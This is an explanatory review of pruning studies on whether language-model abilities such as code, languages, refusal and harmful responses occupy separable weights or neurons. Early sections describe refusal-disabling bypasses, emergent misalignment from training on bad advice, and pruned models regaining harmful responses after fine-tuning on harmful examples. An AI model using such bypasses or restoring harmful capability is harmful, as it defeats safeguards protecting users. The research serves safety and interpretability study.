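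Understanding of harm survived less well than refusal. After the researchers pruned the weights for production, an AI judge's average rating of the models' explanations fell from 4.6 to 4.2 out of 5 in Llama and from 5.0 to 3.9 in the smaller Qwen model. Llama still recognised harmful requests, but it correctly passed only 68 per cent of harmless ones, down from 98. In the reverse experiment, the researchers could prune detection in Qwen and leave the other abilities largely intact. They found no way to do so in Llama, because detection, trivia accuracy and coherence declined together as they pruned more.

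Separable weights need not be close together in the network. Orgad and colleagues pruned only the part of each set that lay within a run of consecutive blocks, each block being an attention layer and the feed-forward layer after it. For refusal, pruning within a run of five to seven blocks, at most 16 per cent of the model, had the same effect as pruning the whole set. For harmful responses, the run had to cover half the blocks in Llama, and in the Qwen models even half was not enough. In the smaller Qwen model, harmfulness was still 0.70 when they pruned only the first half and 0.63 when they pruned only the second, but it fell to 0.13 when they pruned both. Each half may partly compensate for the loss of the other. If harmful responses have a module, it is a functional one spread through much of the network.

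The same method also isolated a second kind of misbehaviour, emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow type of bad advice makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Orgad and colleagues scored the weights using answers from models already trained on bad advice about medicine, extreme sports or finance. They pruned the high-scoring weights from the original model and then trained it on the bad advice. The pruned model learned to give the bad advice just as well, but the misbehaviour spread much less to other subjects. Weights chosen for one type of advice often limited the spread from another. Pruning the weights for harmful responses helped only occasionally, which suggests that the two kinds of misbehaviour rely on largely different weights. Pruning sometimes harmed other abilities, and in one case it noticeably reduced the smaller Qwen model's ability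 to write code.

### The shape of the trade-off

These results come from models pruned by one chosen amount. Orgad and colleagues judge separability by the whole trade-off curve, so they also varied how many weights to target and how many to protect, with trivia questions as the retained task. Each combination gives one point on a curve. A strongly bent curve indicates that an ability is separable, while a nearly straight one indicates that it is entangled.

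They summarise each curve by the largest reduction in harmfulness they could achieve for a given loss of trivia accuracy. With a loss of at most 5 percentage points, they could remove 92 per cent of harmfulness from the aligned version of Llama, which was trained to behave as a safe assistant, and 48 per cent from the pretrained version, which had only learned to predict text. Allowing a loss of 20 points raised these figures to only 95 and 57 per cent.

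Even a network without modules should show some bend. A five-point drop is about 7 per cent of the aligned model's trivia accuracy. The evenly graded network of the previous section loses about 47 per cent of its target task when it loses 7 per cent of its retained task. Aligned Llama loses almost twice as much of its target task, so even grading describes it poorly. Pretrained Llama is close to the evenly graded network at this point in the sweep, although it falls behind later. The comparison is rough because it assumes that performance falls in proportion to the importance of the units removed, and a network with a different mixture of graded units could show more bend.

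The other models complicate the contrast between pretrained and aligned models. The pretrained Qwen models were already highly separable. Pruning reduced their harmfulness by 93 to 94 per cent for the same 5-point loss, against 94 to 96 per cent for the aligned versions. These pretrained models already refused or gave warnings in 40 to 48 per cent of cases, and Orgad and colleagues suspect that the pretraining data included examples of alignment. But a partly trained version of another model, OLMo-3-7B, refused or gave warnings in 45 per cent of cases and was not very separable. The increase in refusals after pruning was a better predictor of separability, with a correlation of 0.66 with the reduction in harmfulness across models and permitted losses.

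That correlation raises the possibility that pruning merely strengthens refusal. The stronger bypass tests this by disabling refusals. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was trained to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training, seemed fairly separable under a weaker bypass, with a 66 per cent reduction for a 5-point loss. Under the stronger bypass, its reduction was only 12 per cent, while the aligned versions of Llama and Qwen still had reductions of 82 to 95 per cent.

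OLMo-3-7B is useful for tracing when the separation appears because its developers released versions from successive stages of training. The model imitates example answers in supervised fine-tuning and learns to favour aligned answers over misaligned ones in preference optimisation. The table gives the largest reduction in harmfulness for the stated loss of trivia accuracy. The researchers applied the stronger bypass only to the last three stages.

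| Version, after | Weaker bypass, 5-point loss | Stronger bypass, 5-point loss | Stronger bypass, 10-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 37% | – | – |
| Mid-training | 46% | – | – |
| Long-context training | 70% | – | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 39% | 39% |
| Preference optimisation | 98% | 83% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 73% | 96% |

Orgad and colleagues interpret the figures as reflecting two stages of training. The first gives the model a tendency to refuse, which pruning can strengthen. The second, possibly preference optimisation, concentrates the critical parts of generating harmful responses into weights that pruning can remove. The jump from 39 to 83 per cent under the stronger bypass fits this account well.

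The cause is less certain. Separability was already rising between mid-training and long-context training, although according to Orgad both stages used much the same alignment data. She said in the talk that it was very hard to separate the effects of alignment and further training. Doing so would require training otherwise identical models with and without the alignment data.

Whatever the cause, separability in OLMo grew gradually, which fits poorly with the view that a network either has a module or does not. It fits better with the view that individual weights are sharply specialised, because the number of specialised weights could have grown during training. Separability also increased with model size. In a sweep of four aligned Qwen models, harmful responses were inseparable at 1.5 billion parameters, separable with significant side effects at 7 billion, and most separable at 14 and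 32 billion.

### Why factual knowledge would not come out

As a control, Orgad and colleagues applied the same procedure to factual knowledge, because a method that could separate any two abilities would be little evidence of how networks are organised. They scored weights on 1,000 trivia questions and pruned by different amounts. This time the curve was close to a straight line in all three models, meaning that the models lost the ability to produce harmful responses roughly in proportion to the facts they lost.

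The control is informative because it swaps the roles of the two tasks. Pruning away harmful responses largely spares factual recall, but pruning away factual recall also damages harmful responses. One explanation is that a useful harmful answer needs the same knowledge and command of language as any other answer, plus something of its own that pruning can remove. Factual recall may have no comparable part, or the procedure may have failed to find it. Orgad and colleagues don't claim that harmfulness is the only separable ability, but the result counts against the idea that language models consist entirely of modules.

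It also fits the researchers' limited claim about the pruned weights, which is that they are necessary for harmful responses, at least in the intact model, but not sufficient. When the researchers kept only those weights and zeroed all the others, the model collapsed. The pruned weights are therefore not a circuit, and the full mechanism must include general language components that many other tasks use.

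Removing the set also does not erase what the model knows. After further training on a small number of harmful examples, the pruned models largely regained the ability to produce harmful responses, though more of their answers had the form of a harmful response without useful content than those of unpruned models given the same training. An AI judge rated how useful the answers would be to a malicious person. The median rating was 9 out of 10 for the unpruned models, and ratings tended to be lower for the pruned ones.

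It is unclear which weights produce the recovered ability. The pruned weights could change during the extra training, so the model could have rebuilt them or learned to use others. Someone at the talk asked Orgad whether repeating the scoring would identify the same weights, and she said she didn't know. She mentioned earlier work, with a different pruning method, in which researchers retrained a model and then set the pruned weights to zero again. That did not work, she said, because the model had learned an alternative path during retraining.

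## The case for a continuum

If units differ only in how much of their work they do for each task, each further loss on the target task during a pruning sweep should bring a larger loss on the retained task than the last, with no sharp boundary. Pochinkov found roughly this pattern in his 2023 and 2024 sweeps. Most of the language models he pruned date from 2022 and 2023, and those in his main experiments had at most 6.9 billion parameters, so his figures don't describe current systems.

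### Code, text and Python

In his 2023 report, Pochinkov pruned Meta's OPT and Galactica models and condensed each trajectory into a separability percentage.

| Pair of tasks | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Code and general text | 45–65% | 65–75% |
| Python and code in general | 0–20% | 20–35% |

An evenly graded network, with no boundaries, would score 67 per cent, and the larger models scored about that for code and text. For Python in the smallest models, targeted pruning did hardly better than random pruning.

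The report also plotted the neurons' scores, which give more direct evidence about single units than a trajectory does. In the feed-forward layers of a Galactica model with 1.3 billion parameters, the ratios of activity on code to activity on text formed a smooth spread rather than the separate clusters that sharply divided groups would produce. A small number of neurons were more than ten times as active on code as on text, which corresponds to a specificity above 0.82, and some others were less than a tenth as active. In the OPT model of the same size, the distribution was much sharper, and a few neurons stood out as specialised for code. Pochinkov suspected that the difference came from OPT's biases, which tend to hold its neurons' activity down, or from its activation function. If so, specialisation can look more graded in one network than in another for reasons that have little to do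 with how they organise code.

He acknowledged the study's flaws. Few people care about next-token prediction for its own sake, and a small change in it can mean a large change in ability, so he thought it might be better to look only at the start of each trajectory, where the results could be worse. His general text still included code, which probably made the tasks look less separable than they are. He had also changed datasets without updating his list of common tokens to skip. Most importantly, the percentage measures what his pruning could separate, not how separable the tasks are. The curves were also not always smooth, since accuracy sometimes rose after further pruning.

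### The rising price of forgetting code

*Dissecting Language Models* repeated the experiment in fifty steps and with more families of models. In OPT-6.7B, the largest OPT model tested, pruning that lowered code accuracy by about 35 per cent lowered accuracy on general text by about 5 per cent, and pruning that lowered code accuracy by about 80 per cent lowered text accuracy by about 20 per cent. The paper calls the forgetting "fairly continuous" in the number of neurons pruned. When the same model's perplexity on text had doubled, its perplexity on code had risen 64-fold.

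The two accuracy figures fit an evenly graded network better than one with sharp groups and a common pool, though this comparison, like the earlier ones with these imaginary networks, is rough. Up to the first measurement, OPT-6.7B lost seven points on code for each point on text, but between the first and second it lost only three. An evenly graded network that had lost 5 and then 20 per cent on text would have lost 40 and then 69 per cent on code, which is not far from the real figures. In a network with sharp groups and a common pool, the gap between the two losses should stop growing once the target's own units have gone. In OPT-6.7B the gap grew from 30 points to 60 after performance on text had already begun to fall.

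How much code and text separated also depended on which units the researchers removed. The table gives the largest gap between the losses on code and on text at any step, in percentage points. If these are relative losses, as in the trajectories, the evenly graded network would score 50 and a perfectly sharp one would score 100.

| Model | Feed-forward neurons | Attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
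| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |

Removing whole attention heads separated the tasks least. On a more lenient accuracy measure, the gap between tasks in OPT-1.3B after 20 steps was 65.6 points for feed-forward neurons, 37.6 for attention neurons and 15.1 for heads. A head contains many neurons, and if some matter more for one task and some for another, the head as a whole will look general.

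Pythia's low figure for feed-forward neurons surprised the researchers. It was the only one of these families trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training. They had expected dropout to make a network more redundant and its tasks harder to separate, but the results suggested that it makes neurons more specialised. The families differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropout. If dropout does increase specialisation, though, an ordinary training setting can raise or lower it, which fits a continuum better than a strict division between networks with modules and networks without them.

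One result was abrupt. When the researchers pruned Llama 2 7B to stop it producing toxic comments, two steps that each removed 0.5 per cent of the feed-forward and attention neurons reduced its score on a test of general knowledge to zero and raised its perplexity above 100,000. They suspect that the cuts had reached a few "critical neurons" in the feed-forward layers. Because the model lost all its abilities at once, the collapse shows that neurons can differ enormously in their overall importance, not that the pruning had reached the boundary of a module.

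### Similar tasks are harder to separate

In both of Pochinkov's studies, Python was harder to separate from code than code was from general text. This makes sense because Python is a kind of code, and most of what helps a model predict one should help it predict the other. Single classes of image are at the other extreme. In a classifier trained on 100 classes, pruning cut accuracy on rockets from 93.9 per cent to zero, while accuracy on the other classes fell only from 89.8 to 89.4 per cent. For mushrooms, accuracy fell from 94.7 to 3 per cent, again with almost no effect on the other classes. Recognising birds was also highly separable from recognising everything else. These results come from different models and kinds of task, and the researchers did not measure similarity independently, so the ordering is plausible but not established as a general rule.

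Pochinkov and two colleagues examined related classes more closely in *Modularity in Transformers* (2024), which covers a vision transformer and the language model Mistral 7B. Related image classes shared neurons, so pruning the neurons for one class tended to damage performance on its neighbours. Pruning for one class could hurt a second class more than pruning for the second hurt the first. A single measure of how similar two tasks are therefore can't predict how pruning for each will affect the other.

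In the vision transformer, pruning was also less selective when it aimed for an 80 per cent fall in performance on the target class than when it aimed for 50. The evenly graded network shows the same pattern. It loses about 9 per cent of its performance on the retained task for a 50 per cent fall on the target, and about 31 per cent for an 80 per cent fall. The researchers suspected that the cause was instead the attention layers, which they had left unmodified. If part of the ability resides there, pruning only feed-forward neurons has to remove shared ones to lower performance on the target class further.

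Randomly initialised networks, which have learned nothing, showed similar patterns of shared neurons, and this weakens the case from overlap. Pictures that resemble each other will produce similar activations in almost any network, so a neuron active for two kinds of bird has not necessarily learned anything about birds. Overlap is evidence of learned organisation only to the extent that it exceeds the overlap in an untrained network.

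### Sweeps on newer models

Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, ran pruning sweeps on Qwen2.5 models specialised for mathematics or for programming. They scored the models on whole problems, by whether the final answer was right or the program passed its tests, which addresses one of Pochinkov's objections to his own work. In their main sweep, they tried to preserve the speciality by removing the feed-forward neurons that were least active on maths or code relative to question answering and everyday conversation. They avoided comparing maths with code because earlier work suggests that the two share underlying structure.

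| Neurons removed | Maths, 7B | Maths, 1.5B | Code, 7B | Code, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 84% | 85% | 63% |
| 5% | 93% | 82% | 82% | 48% |
| 10% | 92% | 82% | 79% | 45% |
| 20% | 86% | 69% | 66% | 33% |
| 35% | 58% | 22% | 43% | 7% |

If a large group of neurons served only conversation and question answering, removing it should not have hurt performance on the speciality. Three of the models instead declined slowly at first, then faster after 15 to 20 per cent pruning, which resembles the older curves. The small code model does not fit this pattern, since it lost 15 points in the first 5 per cent. The faster decline may also have a cause unrelated to specialisation, because heavily pruned models often got stuck in loops or failed to stop writing. Random pruning did more damage at every level, so the ranking did carry information.

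Siam and colleagues then reversed the order and removed the neurons most selective for the speciality. Removing about 10 per cent made performance on maths or code collapse completely, while the other tasks stayed relatively stable. The evenly graded network would lose only 19 per cent of its target task after such a cut, so these models seem to concentrate their speciality in far fewer neurons.

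It is hard to say how much more concentrated they are. A maths solution fails if any essential step fails. If a solution has 50 steps and damage leaves the model 95 per cent reliable on each, it will solve only about 8 per cent of problems correctly, so a modest loss can look like a collapse. The scoring for the other tasks was more lenient. It compared the meaning of the model's answer with that of a reference answer, so a damaged model could still receive a partial score for an answer on the right subject. The models had also received extra training in their speciality, which may have made them more specialised than a general model.

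*SelectInfer* (Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues, 2026), a paper on running models on cheap hardware, adds a smaller piece of evidence. It lists the 40 per cent of neurons most active in each layer of Llama 3.2 3B during question answering, summarisation and translation. The lists for different tasks overlapped by 68 to 72 per cent in one comparison and by 24 to 26 per cent in another. *SelectInfer* concludes that the model has a shared core plus neurons specific to each task. But two random lists would share 40 per cent of their members and have a Jaccard index of 25 per cent, so the lower figure may be no better than chance. The 40 per cent cut-off would also sort neurons into two groups even if the network had no such division.

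### Many languages in one network

Multilingual models offer a larger family of related tasks. Researchers usually prune whatever one language does not need and compare the subnetworks that remain for different languages. They seldom try to remove a model's ability to handle a language. Many of these studies train the subnetwork further before testing it, so the results reflect what it can learn to do as well as what it already did.

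Foroutan, Banaei and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language-neutral Sub-networks in Multilingual Language Models*, studied eleven languages in mBERT, a model trained on 104. They trained it on a task in one language, removed the smallest weights, reset the rest to their original values and repeated the cycle until half the weights were gone. Two random subnetworks of that size would have a Jaccard index of 33 per cent. Two runs for the same language averaged between 92 and 99 per cent, depending on the task. Subnetworks for different languages overlapped more than random ones would, but less than two runs for the same language.

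How well a subnetwork worked for another language depended on the task. The French and English subnetworks worked for every other language tested when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. But when the task was to fill in missing words, which requires the vocabulary of a particular language, no subnetwork worked as well for another language as that language's own. Transfer also became considerably worse when the researchers removed 80 per cent of the weights instead of 50. Foroutan and colleagues suggest that the network has a language-neutral component and a component specific to each language, and that heavy pruning loses the neutral one. A continuum would also explain this, because if weights vary in how many languages they help, heavier pruning for one language will tend to keep the weights that mainly help that language.

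*Data-Efficient Cross-Lingual Transfer with Language-Specific Subnetworks*, from the same year, comes closer to the graded view. It reports that most parameters in its model are shared by at least a few languages and so lie "somewhere between purely language-specific and fully universal". Each parameter is still either in or out of a given language's subnetwork, so only the number of languages sharing it varies. *Probing Structured Pruning on Multilingual Pre-trained Models* (2022) also found differences of degree between pairs of languages. With half the model pruned, even the most distant pairs disagreed on only about 30 per cent of the parts to keep, compared with the half expected by chance.

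Attention heads show weaker signs of specialisation. In *Examining Modularity in Multilingual LMs via Language-Specialized Subnetworks*, Choenni, Shutova and Garrette (2023) estimated which training examples most influenced a model's answers. Switching from the full model to a language's own subnetwork of heads usually raised that language's share of the 100 most helpful examples, but only by 1 to 8 percentage points. Random subnetworks, which they tested for German, produced no such rise. On one task, the English subnetwork contained all the heads in the German and Russian ones.

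In a more recent study, *Language Bias in Self-Supervised Learning For Automatic Speech Recognition*, Storey, Harte and Bell (2025) trained the speech model XLS-R on one language, removed between 0 and 90 per cent of its weights, and trained the remaining subnetwork on the same language or another. Removing half the weights did little harm, and the choice of subnetwork made a pronounced difference only when at least 70 per cent were removed. Tests that stopped at 50 per cent would therefore have shown little sign of language-specific parts.

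With 90 per cent of weights pruned, the English and Spanish subnetworks still had a Jaccard index of 81 per cent, against about 5 per cent by chance. Each shared about 89 per cent of its weights with the other, but the remaining 11 per cent had a large effect on English. A Spanish-trained model using the Spanish subnetwork had a character error rate of 98 per cent on English after training on it. With the English subnetwork, the rate was 42 per cent. On Spanish, switching to the English subnetwork raised the error rate only from 23 to 27 per cent. Two subnetworks can therefore overlap heavily even when one language depends on the few weights that differ.

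Overlap did not follow how closely the languages are related either. The subnetworks for Catalan and Asturian, both close relatives of Spanish, overlapped slightly more with English than with Spanish. Storey and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which English had by far the largest share. The similarity that affects separability may therefore depend as much on a model's training history as on the tasks.

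### From the curves to the units

Several of these findings support a continuum. As pruning proceeds, each further loss on the target task comes with a larger loss on the retained task, and the trajectory has no clear corner. Neurons' scores are spread smoothly in at least one model. Separability takes many values between none and nearly complete, depending on the pair of tasks, the kind of unit and the family of models. A single assumption, that units vary by degree in how specific they are to a task, would account for all of this. Explaining it with sharp modules would require assuming a shared pool of units of a different size for each pair of tasks.

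Variation between pairs of tasks is good evidence that separability is a matter of degree, but weak evidence about single units, which may still be sharply divided. The claim that units themselves are graded depends on the shape of the trajectories and the spread of the scores, and both depend on how well the scores measure importance.

Defenders of sharp modules can reply that the scores are crude and blur a real boundary. Suppose half the units in a network serve only code and half serve only text, but pruning aimed at code also removes some text units that were ranked too high by mistake. If these make up one in eight of the units pruned until code performance has fallen by 35 per cent, and one in four after that, code will have lost 35 per cent when text has lost 5 per cent, and 80 per cent when text has lost 20 per cent. These losses match the figures for OPT-6.7B, even though no unit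 in this network serves both code and text.

The scores could contain such mistakes, because activity is only an indirect guide to importance, and *Dissecting Language Models* suggests that better measures may exist. Orgad and colleagues estimated the effect of single weights. For harmful responses in aligned models, they found a curve that bends more sharply than an even gradation would produce, although they studied a different ability in different models.

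Better scores do not always reveal a boundary, though. The same weight-level method produced a nearly straight curve when the target was factual knowledge. Crude scoring alone also would not explain why Python was so much harder to separate from code than code was from text, since Pochinkov used the same kind of score for both pairs of tasks. It could still exaggerate the difference, because the true ratios lie closer together when two tasks are similar, so an error of a given size puts more neurons in the wrong order.

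## The case that skills have no place in individual units

The arguments for sharp modules and for a continuum both rest on the assumption that each neuron or weight does a definite share of the work for each task. They differ only on how those shares are distributed. On the third view, a skill is a pattern across many units, so even a perfectly accurate importance score for each unit would measure the wrong thing.

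### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a text is in French. The network can represent a feature by a direction, a fixed pattern of activation across several neurons. Suppose two neurons represent two features, "code" and "prose". Code at full strength gives both neurons an activation of 0.71. Prose at full strength gives the first neuron 0.71 and the second −0.71. Later layers can recover the code feature by adding the activations and the prose feature by subtracting the second from the first. The subtraction gives zero on pure code and the addition gives zero on pure prose, so the features don't interfere.

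A sweep over neurons can't detect this separation. Both neurons are equally active for code and prose, and removing either one halves the strength of both features, so each neuron has a specificity of 0. If performance follows strength, the trajectory runs down the diagonal and the separability is 0 per cent. But a researcher could subtract the average of the two activations from each neuron. That would erase the code feature and leave prose unchanged, for a separability of 100 per cent.

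A neuron's specificity depends on its angle to the feature directions. If θ is the angle between the code direction and the first neuron's axis, and the prose direction is at right angles to the code direction, removing that neuron reduces the strength of code by a fraction cos²θ and that of prose by sin²θ. The neuron's specificity is the difference, cos 2θ. At 45 degrees, as above, it is 0. At 30 degrees, the losses are 75 and 25 per cent, so it is 0.5. A network with many such pairs at different angles would show a smooth spread of specificities, even though the two features in each pair are perfectly separate. The spread of neuron scores that supports a continuum could arise in this way.

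Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use "superposition" only for features whose directions overlap but which a network can still tell apart, so mixed neurons alone don't qualify. Some overlap is unavoidable when a layer has more features than neurons, because it has only as many dimensions as neurons. For example, a third feature can be added to the two neurons by spacing the three directions 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, the other two read −0.5. A later neuron that turns negative values into zeros will discard these false readings. But when two features are active together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, so the arrangement works well only if this rarely happens.

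*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that small networks learn to store extra features like this when the features are sparse, meaning rarely active. When the five features were often active, a network with room for two gave each of the two most important its own direction and ignored the other three. The paper also notes that some neurons in real networks cleanly match a single feature, although this seems rare in large language models.

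When features overlap, removing one feature's direction also weakens the others. In the three-feature example, erasing one direction completely weakens each of the other two features by a quarter. A researcher could avoid this by measuring how active the unwanted feature is, setting negative readings to zero, and subtracting only that amount. When only one of the other features is active, the reading is zero and the subtraction changes nothing. How well the features can be separated therefore depends on how they are read as well as on their directions. Shi and colleagues give an extreme case in which a single dimension carries two features. As the features become sparser, a readout that can set negative values to zero recovers both almost perfectly, while any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

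### Skills that build on one another

*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) uses an artificial task to study how trained networks arrange related skills. Each input is a string of 18 task bits and 6 control bits. Each control bit has its own three task bits, and when it is on, the network must report whether an odd number of them are ones. When three control bits are on together, the network must answer the same question about all nine of their task bits. The answer for nine bits follows from the three smaller answers, so the combined skill can build on the simple ones. The networks learned two families of skills, each with three simple skills and their combination. The families shared no task bits, so a network could in principle have used separate neurons for each.

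The combined skills depend heavily on the simple ones. In a larger version, with four simple skills of four bits each, 27 of 40 networks learned the combination within two billion examples when the training data also included the simple skills, while none of the 40 networks trained on the combination alone did.

Michaud and colleagues then tried to remove the second family's combined skill while keeping the first's. They scored each neuron only by how much removing it changed the loss on the skill to keep, and pruned the lowest-scoring neurons first. Performance on that skill soon fell, so after pruning they trained the networks on it for 1,000 more steps. That is too few to learn the skill from scratch, so a recovery means that part of the mechanism had survived. Even when they pruned as far as they could while still recovering 98 per cent accuracy on the first family's combined skill, they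 could often recover some of the second's too. In the intact networks, some neurons were important for skills in both families.

The degree of entanglement varied widely with the network's width and random starting weights. In some networks, the same procedure removed the unwanted skill completely. Training on this task can therefore leave skills separate, but it doesn't ensure that they will be.

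A penalty on the weights can supply that pressure. Michaud and colleagues trained the networks for a further 10,000 steps on the skill they wanted to keep, and added to the loss

λ · Σ_g √(Σ_{i in g} θ_i²)

Here each group g contains one neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights θ_i, and the penalty strength λ was 0.001. Because of the square root, the penalty is smaller when weight is concentrated in a few neurons. Two neurons of size 1 add 2 to the sum, while one neuron with the same total of squared weights adds √2, about 1.41. After this training, the researchers could prune more neurons without losing the first skill, and they could not recover the second at any level of pruning. The result shows that training can gather one skill into fewer neurons and remove another, not that the skills were already in separate places.

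Michaud and colleagues also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to predict Python code. In one comparison, they removed half of the feed-forward neurons and a fifth of the residual stream's dimensions, either by estimated importance or at random, and then retrained the model on Python. Pruning by importance did less damage at first, but after 5,365 steps of retraining the two models had nearly the same loss. The one pruned by importance had regained the original loss of about 1.3, and the randomly pruned one had reached 1.301. They infer that the model has no distinct set of Python neurons, or at least none that their importance scores could identify.

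This is weak evidence that the skill has no location. The initial advantage suggests that the scores carried information, and retraining may have rebuilt what random pruning removed. The scores were also poor for the residual stream, where they had a correlation of 0.05 with the true effects of removal on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.80 for neurons. And because the researchers tested the pruned models only on Python, the experiment can't show whether Python was separable from anything else.

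*Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* had a similar result for larger parts of language models. It links skills to the datasets that need them, and datasets to the parts of the model that pruning shows are important for them. It then groups parts that serve similar skills into communities. In Llama and the chat models Llama-Chat and Vicuna, each community had a distinctive mixture of skills, but groups of related skills did not match human categories such as memory, language and social cognition. Training only the community associated with a set of skills changed the trained weights more than training the same number of random parts did, but accuracy was not clearly better. Training every part gave the best accuracy.

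The study compares this organisation to the brains of birds and small mammals, in which specialised regions depend heavily on one another. But a skill can have a definite place in a network without fitting a category from psychology. The training experiment also tests where a model can learn more, which may not be where its existing skill is. The study's results are evidence against a neat match between parts of a network and human abilities, but much weaker evidence against specialised neurons inside the large parts it examined.

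### Counting directions instead of weights

If networks organise their work by direction, counting units should overstate how much of a network a task needs. Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) tested this in small networks in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*. They trained "student" networks with 3 to 20 hidden neurons to imitate a "teacher" network with ten hidden neurons and random weights. Ten neurons are enough to do the task, so the extra capacity of wider students is largely redundant.

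The researchers looked for the changes to a student's weights that most alter its behaviour. They measured the change in behaviour over n inputs x by

L(θ) = (1/2n) · Σ ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)‖²

where θ* is the full set of trained weights, θ is an altered set, and f is the network's output. L is zero at θ*. It rises steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others, and each direction can combine all the weights in the network. The researchers ordered the directions from steepest to flattest. Starting with every weight at zero, they restored the trained weights one direction at a time until the error fell to a chosen level. The number of directions this takes is the behavioural recovery rank.

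Each neuron added to a student brings 21 parameters. Up to the teacher's width, each added neuron also raised the rank by about 10.8. Beyond that width, it raised the rank by only 1.7, yet three one-shot pruning methods had to keep more and more parameters for the same performance. Matveev and colleagues conclude that the redundancy lies along combinations of weights, so removing weights or neurons one by one can't fully expose it.

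Part of the gap disappeared when they recalculated the best output weights after each removal. Pruning whole neurons then also levelled off near the teacher's width, but the two methods that prune single weights did not. Some of the extra neurons had therefore seemed necessary only because the remaining ones had not been allowed to compensate. On images of handwritten digits, the rank kept growing with the network's width, although pruning still kept more parameters than the rank.

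The comparison also favours directions for a reason unrelated to skills. One direction takes as many numbers to write down as the whole network, so ten directions are not a smaller description than a thousand weights. The directions aren't uniquely natural either, since doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves these networks' outputs unchanged but can change the rank. Because each network had only one task, the study can't establish whether directions separate two tasks better than neurons do.

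### Removing a capability with a low-rank edit

Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, tried to remove one capability from Llama-3.2-1B and spare the rest. They left the original weights W in place and trained a small correction to each weight matrix they edited:

W + (α/r) · B · A

A projects the layer's input onto r directions, B maps the result to r directions in the output, and α scales the correction. The experiment used r = 2, so the correction can alter every weight in the matrix, but only in a pattern built from two pairs of directions. Training pushed the model to assign equal probability to right and wrong answers on the target task. Other loss terms kept the correction small and penalized its effect on ordinary text.

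For comparison, the researchers used eight existing methods to find important components and then disrupted them with noise. In both approaches, they changed only ten components per task. The table compares SCALPEL with whichever of the eight methods reduced accuracy on the target task most. The general score is the average accuracy on 24 other tasks, which was 0.50 before any change.

| Target task | SCALPEL: points lost | SCALPEL: general score | Component method: points lost | Component method: general score |
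|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 20 | 0.49 | 18 | 0.45 |
| Common sense | 21 | 0.47 | 18 | 0.18 |
| Indirect objects | 43 | 0.49 | 38 | 0.04 |
| Moral reasoning | 28 | 0.50 | 25 | 0.38 |
| Analogies | 20 | 0.48 | 11 | 0.38 |

The two methods differ mainly in how much they damage other abilities. With 20 to 40 test questions per task, a difference of two or three points on the target is about one question. Fu and colleagues also trained SCALPEL's corrections to spare general text but did not train the noise, which gave SCALPEL an advantage unrelated to directions. A fairer test would train an edit to single neurons or weights for the same two aims.

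Fu and colleagues also found that corrections with r = 8 were often less effective than those with r = 2, which they take as evidence that capabilities occupy few dimensions. Accuracy on common sense fell by 3 points with r = 8 and by 21 with r = 2. But a correction with r = 8 can reproduce any correction with r = 2, so the weaker results must come from the training. The researchers accept that other directions, or fewer of them, may also work. An edit can also disable a skill by blocking one step, even if the rest of the skill is carried out elsewhere.

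### Why neurons and weights are not arbitrary

If units had no special relation to skills, the sweeps that removed harmful responses or single image classes should not have worked. In *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026) add a case with computer code. They ranked every weight in three language models by its importance for code in ten programming languages, and again for Wikipedia text in six human languages. Like Orgad and colleagues, they pruned only weights that ranked high for the target task and not for the retained one. They used the top 0.5 per cent of each ranking and compared the damage with that from a size-matched control. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. All the coding problems were in Python, which was not among the ten languages.

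| Model | Code: intact | Code: pruned | Code: control | Maths: intact | Maths: pruned | Maths: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.8 | 0 | 59.8 | 81.5 | 18.0 | 74.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 38.4 | 0 | 32.3 | 54.0 | 32.0 | 39.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 48.8 | 0 | 47.0 | 68.5 | 55.5 | 63.5 |

The pruned models lost between about 2 and 10 points on a test of common sense. They lost more on maths, where all three models' scores fell further than in the control. Kum and colleagues therefore call the weights "code-biased rather than code-exclusive". All-or-nothing scoring may exaggerate the loss, as in the sweeps by Siam and colleagues.

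The researchers repeated the ranking after compressing the models, and also compared fully retrained models with versions retrained by a low-rank method. A typical new ranking selected only about 60 per cent of the original weights, whereas ranking the same model again with different text selected over 92 per cent. Removing the original set still eliminated or nearly eliminated coding in the altered models. In 20 of 21 comparisons, removing the weights that both rankings selected did more damage than removing those selected by only one, but removing the shared weights alone reduced coding to zero in only four. Particular weights clearly matter, but the set changes too much to be treated as a fixed place where the skill is stored.

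Some behaviours depend on a small number of neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 feed-forward neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes other small groups, including neurons that help with arithmetic by detecting what range a number falls in.

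The activation function also gives a reason to expect feed-forward neurons to be meaningful. It acts on each neuron separately, so mixing the neurons' inputs together would change what the layer computes. The residual stream has no such function, so there is less reason to expect its features to line up with individual dimensions. The third view could therefore be right about the residual stream and attention layers but largely wrong about feed-forward neurons. This would fit Pochinkov's sweeps, in which feed-forward neurons separated code from text better than attention neurons did in three of four models.

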